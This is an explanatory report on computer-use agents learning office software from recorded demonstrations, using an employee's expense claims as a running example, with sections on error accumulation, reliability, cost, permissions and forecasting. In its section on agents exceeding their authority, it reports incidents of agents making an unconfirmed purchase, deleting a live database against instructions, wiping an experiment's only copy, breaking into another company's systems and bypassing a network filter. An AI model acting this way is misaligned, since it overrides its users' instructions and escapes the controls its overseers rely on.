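The live gains in *LearnAct* belong with the Salesforce results, as evidence about new data rather than different tasks, because the paper's examples show the same task with new values. In one, the recording shows someone looking up how much almond flour a taco recipe needs, and the agent then has to look up the buckwheat groats. Besides the two models covered earlier, a newer one, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 47.6% to 56.9% with one demonstration.

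In the same study, the researchers also trained UI-TARS on the demonstrations instead of putting them in its input. The trained version had slightly higher step accuracy on the recorded test, at 84.3% compared with 82.8%, but it completed only 23.7% of the live tasks, where the values change, compared with 32.8%. The researchers attributed this to the model memorising the demonstrated runs. This gives the employee another reason to keep her recording as a document the agent can consult.

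### Tutorial videos made for someone else

People often learn software from videos that cover the general subject rather than their exact task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, tested whether agents can do the same. For each OSWorld task, their system searched YouTube, discarded irrelevant results and used a vision-language model to work out what the person in the video had clicked and typed. It then cut each video into short segments, each with a stated goal. Before each action, the agent could choose one segment to look at, or none.

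The system found useful videos for 211 of the 361 tasks, an average of 3.6 for each. The researchers also tested WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, including an online shop, a forum modelled on Reddit and the software-development site GitLab. YouTube has no tutorials for websites that exist only in a benchmark, so they used videos that another team had recorded for VideoWebArena, a benchmark built on the same sites. Those videos teach the skills that the tasks need, but they do not match the tasks one for one. GPT-5 mini ran the agent throughout. The success rates were:

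| Tasks | No tutorial | Written tutorial | Video transcript only | Video segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 211 tasks with videos | 46.8% | 44.0% | 46.7% | 50.3% |
| OSWorld, all 361 tasks | 41.0% | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| WebArena, all sites tested | 47.3% | – | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| WebArena, GitLab | 33.9% | – | 42.0% | 44.1% |
| WebArena, Reddit | 60.2% | – | 53.6% | 60.6% |

The OSWorld gain is 2.1 points over the whole benchmark, or about seven tasks. It could be luck, because another model's scores on this benchmark varied by about 2.2 points from run to run. The WebArena gain is twice as large and more convincing, and most of it comes from GitLab, where the agent was weakest. The transcripts alone produced most of the GitLab gain, but they lowered the score on Reddit by nearly 7 points. An agent that already knows how to post on a forum seems to do worse when it also has to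 read an explanation.

The WebArena result, a gain of about 4 points, comes closest in these studies to testing the hardest case, in which a recording of one task helps an agent finish a different task in the same software. It also resembles what a firm could do for its own portal. YouTube will have no videos about the employee's software, but her firm may have training videos for new staff.

How the agent was shown the video also mattered a lot. Liu and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time and reran the 211 OSWorld tasks. With no video, the agent succeeded on 46.8% of tasks. It did slightly worse when it saw one long demonstration covering a whole video instead of choosing segments (45.8%), when the step that discards irrelevant actions was removed (46.6%), and when it got the text of each segment without screenshots (45.6%). With only one video per task, it succeeded on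 46.9%.

This supports the Tencent team's report, made without a controlled test, that a whole recording can confuse an agent. The full system gained 3.5 points, but that gain almost disappeared in every simplified version.

### Handling a rejected claim

The Tencent team's 45 office tasks test learning across tasks more directly, because each comes with a human recording of a related task. So far the team has run only the ten-task pilot, which gave unstable results.

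Even the full test would not cover correcting a rejected claim. The Turin claim has the same structure as the Lyon claim, but to correct a rejected claim, the agent must find it in a different list, read the reason for the rejection and edit one field without changing the others. The recording shows none of these steps. It does show what a correct claim looks like, and a capable agent might use that to spot the mistake.

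A researcher could test this in the portal by running the agent on the same rejected claims under four conditions: with no recording, with one from an unrelated program, with one of someone filing a claim, and with one of someone correcting another rejected claim. The difference in results between the filing recording and the unrelated one would show how much knowing the portal helps, apart from any benefit of simply having an example. Any further improvement with the correction recording would show how much the agent still lacked after seeing a claim filed.

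A test of this would need many tasks. With 45 tasks, a gain equal to the largest one on the altered tasks in *Work2Skill* would mean only four more successes, which is hard to distinguish from chance without running every task many times.

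## What separates a learned procedure from automated work?

Suppose the agent has studied the Lyon recording and filed the Turin claim correctly. The employee now knows it can do the job once. Before she stops checking its work, she needs to know how often it will fail, what it costs to run, and what else it might do while logged in as her.

### How small errors add up

On the office tasks in OSWorkerBench, *UI-Mate* gives a median of 68 turns for the model Kimi K2.6. Suppose an agent gets each turn right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it cannot undo any of them. Its chance of finishing a job of n turns is then

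P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each turn right 99% of the time finishes about half of its 68-turn jobs (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505). To finish 99% of them, it needs to get about 99.985% of turns right (0.99^(1/68)), which is one error in roughly 6,800 turns instead of one in 100.

Real agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which annotators had marked the first mistake. The agent still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the error. If the agent in the example recovered that often, it would finish 0.505 + 0.495 × 0.305, or about 66%, of its jobs. To reach 99% through recovery alone, it would have to recover in 98% of the runs where it made a mistake.

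Most of those runs were in a command-line terminal, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that use a screen, but one finding probably carries over. Programming agents often recovered from mistakes they hadn't noticed, because the environment showed when something had failed. The terminal agents got less of this feedback and tended to stay stuck. An expense portal may reject a missing date immediately, but it will accept the wrong cost centre.

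Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of an expense report, where an amount in the wrong field can displace a later entry and spoil the final summary. For a given error rate, clustering slightly raises the overall success rate because the errors fall in fewer runs. If 1% of all turns are wrong and each error makes an error on the next turn 12 times more likely, about 54% of 68-turn runs contain no error, compared with 50% when errors are independent.

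The repetitive jobs in OS-Marathon allow a rough test of whether an agent's errors are independent. GPT-5.4 finished 16.2% of the jobs that take a person up to 100 steps and 6.8% of those that take 100 to 200. If the longer jobs are about twice as long, independent errors would predict a success rate of 0.162², or 2.6%, on them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed, and suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

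### What the risk per minute implies

The same argument can use time instead of turns. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, rates models by their 50% time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the risk of failure per minute is constant, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it was only a sixth to a quarter.

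Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. A common formula for this is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here S is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and κ sets how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. A κ of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means falling risk. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and values of about 0.63 to 0.82 reproduce METR's ratios. But the paper argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same curve even if the risk within each task were constant. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish falling risk from a mixture of tasks.

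The shape of the curve matters a great deal for unattended work. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes with constant risk, and less than a minute and a half with a κ of 0.7. Both figures are extrapolations, since METR did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

### Catching mistakes before they count

The most striking result from checking every step is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The system solved a 20-disk puzzle in more than a million model steps by sampling several answers for each step and taking a vote. The effect is easy to calculate for the simplest version, a majority of three. If each answer is wrong with probability ε = 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability

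3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 68 turns, the agent would then finish 98% of its jobs instead of 50%, but only if the errors in the answers are independent. If three copies of a model all misread the firm's travel policy, they will agree on the wrong cost centre. Each vote also costs about three times as much as a single answer.

A second model can also check the work. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to choose the best of several finished runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on programming tasks. The employee could not use Scout this way on the live portal, because the agent would have to file the same claim several times. Larger models are weak at finding errors in long runs, and the best of six found the first mistake in 32.3% of terminal runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that asking an agent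 to correct itself can also make its reasoning worse.

An ordinary program can do some of the checking more cheaply. It could compare the claim's total with the bank charges and count the receipts before the agent ticks the confirmation box. These checks would catch a missing receipt, but not a wrong judgement about which client to bill.

### The same task, many times

Benchmark scores usually come from one run per task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. The table shows results for three models, with three runs per task. The last two columns show results with clearer instructions and with an environment that looked different but worked the same way.

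| Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | All three, clearer instructions | All three, changed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 35.5% |

If Claude had the same 70.2% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 35% of them three times in a row. It actually does so on 61.2%, so there must be many tasks that it nearly always completes and others that it nearly always fails. The employee would therefore learn something from a trial, but it would have to be long. Ten correct claims in a row are still consistent with a true success rate of 74%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is at least 98%, she would need about 150 correct claims in a row.

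Clearer instructions helped all three models, although the researchers could see the scoring scripts when they wrote them, which an ordinary user can't. A demonstration can supply some of the same information. In *UI-Mate*, a demonstration raised the number of office tasks with a perfect score from one to five out of 33. Saved plans help less reliably. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote plans from earlier runs and refined them over two rounds, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's fell slightly.

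The changes in appearance lowered Claude's score by 5.5 points. A robotic process automation script can fail much more severely, stopping altogether when someone renames a field, but these changes were only cosmetic, and a redesigned portal would be a harder test. The type of program also matters. Wu and colleagues found web forms more forgiving than spreadsheets, because an agent can usually undo a mistake in a form, while one stray drag or paste can ruin a spreadsheet.

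Reliability seems to be improving more slowly than ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years on general research and customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults. Overall reliability improved only a little. Their measure of consistency counts an agent that always fails a task as consistent, so it does not track success directly. The agents worked through software tools rather than a screen.

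Rabanser and colleagues also found that recent models' stated confidence is more accurate overall than that of older models, but that on the research tasks they are no better at identifying which of their own answers are wrong. If an agent could flag its doubtful claims, the employee could check only those. Otherwise she has to check them all or accept some errors. The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is not fit to work alone.

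### What a batch of claims costs

If the employee has ten claims to file, each with five receipts, she has 50 items to enter. Wu and colleagues' demonstration of a single item takes about 30 steps, so the batch takes about 1,500 steps. The recordings in *Work2Skill* average 32 actions in about two minutes, or 3.75 seconds per action. At that pace, the batch would take her about 94 minutes.

UI-Mate's desktop program takes a median of 3.03 seconds per step with a tuned model on a machine with eight graphics processors. The model accounts for 2.1 seconds of that, so faster clicking and screen capture would save little. At that speed, the agent would finish the batch in about 76 minutes, only slightly faster than the employee, but she can do something else while it runs.

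Cost is a bigger problem. Agent S2.5, the cheapest agent with useful results in OS-Marathon, cost roughly $5 to $10 per job. The next table is based on the middle of that range and three assumptions: the employee's time costs the firm $40 an hour, she spends two minutes checking each claim, and she redoes every claim the agent gets wrong.

| | Employee alone | Agent finishing 11.5% of claims | Agent finishing 98% of claims |
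|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's charges | – | $75 | $75 |
| Employee's time | 94 minutes | 103 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Total cost | $62 | $144 | $90 |

The 11.5% is GPT-5.4's success rate on whole jobs in OS-Marathon. With that agent, the employee would spend more time than if she did the work herself. An agent that was right 98% of the time would save her over an hour but would still cost more than it saved. With the checks included, it would have to cost less than about $4.80 per claim to save money. If the employee's time cost $80 an hour, the 98% agent would be cheaper than she is, so the result depends heavily on whose time the agent replaces.

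Smaller models could lower the cost. The Tencent team also runs a compressed 9-billion-parameter model on a single Mac, which takes 10 to 20 seconds a step and has no per-step charge. The batch would then take four to eight hours, which is acceptable overnight. But this model is less accurate than the larger one, with 34% strict success on OSWorkerBench compared with 41%.

### Recordings and permissions

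A recording of the Lyon claim would show the employee's bank charges, and perhaps her home address and any message that popped up while she worked. Anthropic's "Record a skill" feature, announced on 21 July 2026, captures the screen, the clicks and the user's spoken commentary. Around the launch, the French site Gameblog reported that Anthropic had not said how long it would keep the recordings or whether it might train models on them. Anthropic may have clarified its policy since. A firm would need to know both before letting staff record work that shows payroll or customer data.

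The UI-Mate App records the demonstration and also saves the screenshots from each run, which users can export as training data. Running the model on the employee's own machine would keep those screenshots there, but the model would be slower and less accurate.

The program's permissions on a Mac are not limited to one task, so an agent that can click in the expense portal can also click in the employee's email. A firm could limit the damage by giving the agent its own account, which can draft claims but not submit them. The employee would then approve each claim herself, so the work would be only partly automated.

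### Agents that exceed their authority

Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. A success rate can therefore miss the failures that would matter most to a firm.

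Such problems also slowed the developers in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

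On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The next pause followed, and it directly affected tool use. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company paused other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, and a computer-use agent's clicks are tool use. The press mostly described this as a pause in training.

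OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A firm would worry about the same fault before giving an agent an employee's login, and better scores on software tasks would not fix it. The delay also shows that agents can have abilities in the laboratory that customers cannot yet use.

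### Working through code instead of the screen

Many programs have an API, a set of commands that other programs can send them directly. If the portal had one, the agent could create each receipt line with one command. A claim with five receipts might take eight commands instead of 150 steps on the screen. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and the agent couldn't recover from errors, it would finish 92% of claims instead of 22%. It would also need fewer model calls and no screenshots, and the firm could let it create drafts but not approve payments.

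This seriously challenges the idea that agents need to learn to use software through its screen. For widely used products with good programming interfaces, recordings of clicks may never matter much. Some agents already use code when they have a choice, as GPT-5.5 did in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. But the employee's portal may not have such an interface, in which case somebody would have to build one.

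Direct commands do not supply the firm's conventions either. The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests worked through software commands, so they could not click the wrong button, but their most common rule violation was getting a charge or refund wrong. An agent with a perfect connection to the portal would still need to learn which cost centre a trip belongs to, and a recording might teach it that even if the agent used none of the recorded clicks.

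A third option is to have an agent turn the recording into a script, run the script for ordinary claims, and take over when it fails. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest combining programs and agents in roughly this way, because programs are dependable while nothing changes and agents can adapt when something does, but they do not test the idea. It would also avoid paying for a model call at every step.

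### How much work firms have handed over

Firms are using more agents, but the main surveys don't measure how much work those agents do by operating software on screen. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reported that the share of US firms of all sizes using AI of any kind rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both surveys cover far more than computer-use agents, so the share of firms that let an agent click through their software unattended is probably much smaller.

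The clearest success so far is in programming, where a person can review the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their errors. Even at OpenAI, which has strong reasons to automate its research, people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent research tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

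## How can the arrival of this ability be forecast?

Forecasters have four main ways to estimate when this ability will arrive: extending the trend in benchmark scores, extending the trend in how long a task agents can complete, splitting the event into conditions and multiplying their probabilities, or asking experts. All four need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. The question "Will agents learn new software from a few demonstrations by 2029?" has no such rules, so two people could watch the same agent in 2029 and answer it differently.

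### A question that someone can settle

A usable forecasting question about the employee's expense claims might be: "By 31 December 2028, will an AI agent that any firm can buy, given at most three recordings per portal, correctly file at least 490 of 500 new claims across five private portals, without human help and for at most $4.80 a claim?" Each condition needs its own definition.

| Clause | Definition | What it prevents |
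|---|---|---|
| Software | Five in-house portals whose screens and manuals have never been public | An agent that already knows the product |
| Demonstrations | At most three unedited recordings per portal, made by ordinary staff | Recordings that experts have cleaned up |
| Transfer | New claims, some of which open fields that no recording shows | Replaying the recorded clicks |
| Success rate | Every required field correct in 490 of 500 claims, with one attempt at each | Partial credit, or picking the best of several attempts |
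| Cost | At most $4.80 a claim for models and machines | An agent that costs more than the employee it replaces |
| Judge | Two accountants with an answer key written before the test, who do not know which claims a person filed | Leniency after the fact |

The test uses 500 claims because a smaller one would be easy to pass by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would get at least 98 out of 100 claims right about 12% of the time. If eight such agents each took the 100-claim test once, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. If passing requires 490 out of 500, a 95% agent would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. But an agent whose true rate is exactly 98% would pass the longer test only about 58% of the time.

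If nobody runs the test, the question resolves "no" even if the ability exists, so the forecast partly depends on whether anyone will pay for the test. A good question therefore names the organisation that will run it and the date.

### How one clause moves the date

OSWorld shows how much such details matter. The date when AI first beat the human score of 72.36% depends on which results count:

| Results that count | First score above 72.36% | Date |
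|---|---|---|
| Any system, as reported by its developer | OSAgent, 76.3% | October 2025 |
| Any system on the official leaderboard | Agent S3, 72.6% | December 2025 |
| The same, with one attempt per task | HIPPO Agent, 74.5% | February 2026 |
| The same, with a single model and no added framework | Holo3, 80.4%, and Kimi K2.6, 73.1% | April 2026 |

The first row comes from Steel.dev and the others from Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. Agent S3 reached its December score by running each task ten times and choosing the best run. With one run per task, it scored 66.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%, about one task short of moving the last date to March.

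The scoring rule can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 50% on OSWorld 2.0 by June 2026 if measured by partial score, but no agent had reached 50% on strict success by early October. A forecaster also cannot simply convert one measure into the other, because the relationship between them varies. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 73.0% and strict success of 28.25% for Simular's agent Sai, compared with 77.9% and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's modified version of the benchmark.

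The scoring method can also change how a forecasting question resolves. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI models, checked against human annotations, to decide whether an agent had met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original benchmark. A question about whether an agent would reach 80% would therefore resolve "yes" under the original scoring and "no" under OSWorld-Pro's.

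### Extending benchmark scores

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through past scores eventually gives an impossible forecast. The logistic model avoids this by following the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the best success rate, t is time, a sets the starting level and b sets the speed. The odds of success grow by a factor of eᵇ per unit of time. To fit the model, a forecaster converts each past score to its logit and finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors.

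The next table applies this to the best score by a single model at each date, with t in months from April 2024. Steel.dev collected most of these scores, which are largely the developers' own figures. The first score is from *OSWorld*, and the July 2025 score is from the official leaderboard. The series leaves out agent frameworks. It also leaves out OSAgent, because its developer trained it on the benchmark's own virtual machines, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because LLM Stats gives no date for the model's scores of 22.0% (*OSWorld Extended*) and 14.9% (*OSWorld Screenshot-only*).

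Fitting only the five scores up to the end of 2025 gives

logit(p) = −1.909 + 0.1331t

so the odds of success doubled about every five months.

| Date | Best single model | Actual score | Fitted or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original tests | 12.2% | 12.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use agent | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 52.2% |
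| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 73.5% (predicted) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 76.0% (predicted) |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 80.5% (predicted) |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | 82.5% (predicted) |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | 86.0% (predicted) |

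The predictions for 2026 were all within 3 points of the actual scores, and the last was almost exact. A second fit, which uses the official leaderboard's agent frameworks from July 2025 onwards, did nearly as well. It was 2 to 5 points too high in the spring, but it predicted 89% for July 2026, when the best framework scored 90.2%.

Some of this accuracy is luck. The first two scores predate July 2025, when XLANG Lab released corrections after about ten people had spent two months on more than 300 reported problems. If the forecaster uses only the three 2025 scores from the corrected tasks, the prediction for August 2026 rises to 94%, which is 8 points too high. That calculation uses the July 2025 date of Claude Sonnet 4's leaderboard entry. Using the May date in the model's identifier instead lowers the prediction to 89%.

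The test conditions also changed in 2026, when Anthropic fixed a zoom tool in its harness and let the model write more in each turn. These changes raised Claude Mythos Preview's score from 79.6% to 85.4%, a gain equal to three months of model progress at the fitted rate.

The most serious problem is near the top of the scale. The fitted line reaches 90% in November 2026, 95% in April 2027 and 99% in May 2028, but Epoch AI found serious errors in roughly 36 of the 361 tasks. Faulty tasks could account for many of the roughly 50 that Qwen3.8-Max failed, though the number is uncertain because some faulty tasks are too easy to pass instead of too hard. A forecaster could give the curve a ceiling of 90%, but fitting that curve to the same five scores predicts only 81% for August 2026. The ceiling cannot be determined from the early scores. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve to its own data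 for the same reason, because small differences early in the curve can produce very different ceilings.

The model also assumes that b stays constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its general index of AI capability to April 2024, the month in which OSWorld appeared. The OSWorld series therefore covers only the faster period and gives no evidence about what a slowdown would look like. One accurate year also can't show which curve is right, because even a straight line through the five scores predicts 88% for August 2026, close to the actual result. That line passes 100% in January 2027.

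### Extending the time horizon

Time horizons avoid the ceiling of a single benchmark by measuring the length of the tasks an agent can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of which take a person a second and others many hours. It recorded more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times. METR then fitted this formula for each agent:

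p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, roughly METR's average, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

In the last step, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

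Under this method, the success-rate clause moves the forecast date back by years. Setting p to 98% in the formula, with β still at 0.6, gives a task about 90 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a difference of 6.5 doublings. Going from completing half the tasks of a given length to completing 98% of them would therefore take about three years and eight months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or a little over two years if it doubles every four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

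According to the same page, a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent could therefore fail every expense claim of a certain kind even if its horizon is much longer than the time a person needs for one.

Agents have now reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent completes most of even the longest tasks, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Long tasks were already scarce. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours behind one model's result, most of them cybersecurity contests, and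 argues that a developer could raise a model's measured horizon by training it on such contests. METR accepts that individual horizons have wide error bars but has more confidence in the trend, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

Forecasts also depend on which trend they extend. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* (March 2026) extends the long-run average, in which horizons double every seven months, and puts eight-hour tasks in 2027. But the same page reports that agents already do coding tasks of more than 14 hours and that horizons doubled every four months in 2024 and 2025, so the long-run average was already out of date.

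### Time horizons for computer use

METR's main tasks do not involve clicking through office software, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. Time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce the actual score. It calls this estimate highly uncertain.

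In March 2025 the horizon for software was about 100 minutes, so a horizon 50 times shorter would be two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives figures that fit this estimate. People took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks, and the best systems when it was written completed a little over 40% of them.

In a rough check against OSWorld 2.0, the trend was about right for Claude Opus 4.8 but too slow for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July. If the two-minute horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached about 23 minutes by May 2026 and 32 minutes by July. Assuming that every OSWorld 2.0 task had the median length of 96 minutes and that β stayed at 0.6, Opus 4.8's strict success rate of 20.6% implies a horizon of about 20 minutes. Opus 5's two listed results, 31.4% and 44.3%, imply 39 and 74 minutes.

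These estimates are crude because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed less than a quarter of the tasks under 45 minutes, so for those models the 50% point lies outside most of the data. But the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much agents still need to improve. At the pace of the recorded demonstrations, a claim with five receipts takes the employee about nine minutes. To complete 98% of nine-minute jobs, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 14 hours, which is 3.5 to 4.4 doublings beyond Claude Opus 5. Those doublings would take 14 to 18 months at one every four months, or 25 to 31 months at one every seven.

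This forecast applies to an agent working from instructions in software like OSWorld 2.0's. A recording of a demonstration might bring the date forward, and an unfamiliar portal might push it back, but the method doesn't account for either.

### Multiplying the conditions

Decomposition can include these missing factors. A forecaster splits the event into conditions and estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For the expense-claim question, they might be:

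P(all) = P(I) × P(T | I) × P(R | I, T) × P(C | I, T, R)

I means that an agent can operate an unfamiliar portal from instructions. T means that it can apply recordings to new claims, R means that it gets 98% of claims right, and C means that it costs at most $4.80 a claim. The vertical bar means "given that". All four refer to the same deadline.

Suppose a forecaster thinks progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the conditions are independent once the speed is known. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

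| Condition | Fast progress | Slow progress | Overall | Given the earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: uses the portal from instructions | 98% | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| T: applies recordings to new claims | 90% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| R: gets 98% of claims right | 70% | 10% | 40% | 58% |
| C: costs at most $4.80 a claim | 90% | 40% | 65% | 88% |
| Product | 56% | 1% | 13% | 28% |

The correct probability is 28%, the average of 56% and 1%. Multiplying the overall figures gives 13%, less than half as much, because it treats the four conditions as unrelated when they share a cause. If an agent has met the first three conditions, the probability that progress was fast rises to 97%, so the fourth condition becomes much more likely too.

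Dependence between the conditions can also make the product of the overall figures too high. For example, an agent might become reliable only through costly voting at every step, so meeting the reliability condition would make the cost condition less likely to be met.

Adding conditions also lowers the result. Eight conditions at 80% each give 17%, so a forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by adding more. A good decomposition has to include alternative routes, such as an agent that turns the recording into a script and doesn't need to click reliably.

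### Asking experts

Experts can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a laboratory's plans or the state of firms' old software. Researchers who survey them can name a year and ask for a probability ("How likely is this by the end of 2028?") or name a probability and ask for a year ("By what year is this 50% likely?"). A consistent person's answers to both questions would fit the same probability curve, but in practice the answers often disagree, so careful researchers ask some respondents one question and some the other.

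A survey usually collects one answer from each person. A forecasting panel gives its members the resolution criteria and background data, collects private estimates, shows everyone the estimates and reasons anonymously, and then asks members to revise their estimates. Keeping the first estimates private prevents a confident member from pulling the others towards one number. Online forecasting platforms let people update at any time, and some give more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good track records.

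Organisers then have to combine the answers, and the result depends on the method. If four experts put the probability at 5%, 20%, 30% and 80%, the mean is 34%, the median is 25%, and averaging the logits (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) gives 28%. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are, while one person's answer can move the mean a long way.

Forecast dates are also hard to combine because some people think the event may never happen. If five experts answer 2028, 2029, 2031, 2040 and "never", the median is 2031, but there is no mean. If the organisers drop "never", the median becomes 2030.

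Adding more experts helps less than it seems to. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n experts has a standard deviation of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a thousand forecasts reduces the error by only about 29% compared with using one expert's forecast. Experts on computer-use agents read the same leaderboards and launch announcements, so their errors are probably correlated. They may also be answering different questions. If one imagines an agent repeating a recorded task in Chrome and another imagines an agent running a firm's expense system unattended, the median of their answers is not a forecast of either.

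### Why transfer from demonstrations has no trend yet

The data do not exist for the most direct method, which would be to extrapolate the trend in agents' success on new tasks after a few demonstrations. The studies from 2025 and 2026 used different software, agents and ways of converting recordings, and they changed the tasks by different amounts. *LearnAct* ran its live tests on phone apps, while *Work2Skill* used desktop and office programs, so the difference between their scores does not measure progress between the two years.

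The logistic model needs at least two comparable scores to set its slope and a third to give any idea of the error. *Work2Skill* provides scores from only one date, and its best result on altered tasks was 54.7%, for Claude Opus 4.8. A forecaster could borrow a slope from OSWorld, a different benchmark, but the forecast would then depend on which OSWorld scores set the slope. Using all five scores up to 2025 puts 98% about 28 months after the *Work2Skill* result, while using the three scores on corrected tasks puts it about 16 months after.

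Extrapolating the paired gain would be worse. The gain shrinks as agents get better without help, so a decline could mean either that agents have become worse at learning from recordings or that they no longer need them. A forecaster needs the trend in the final score with a demonstration, plus a separate baseline to show how much of that score came from the recording.

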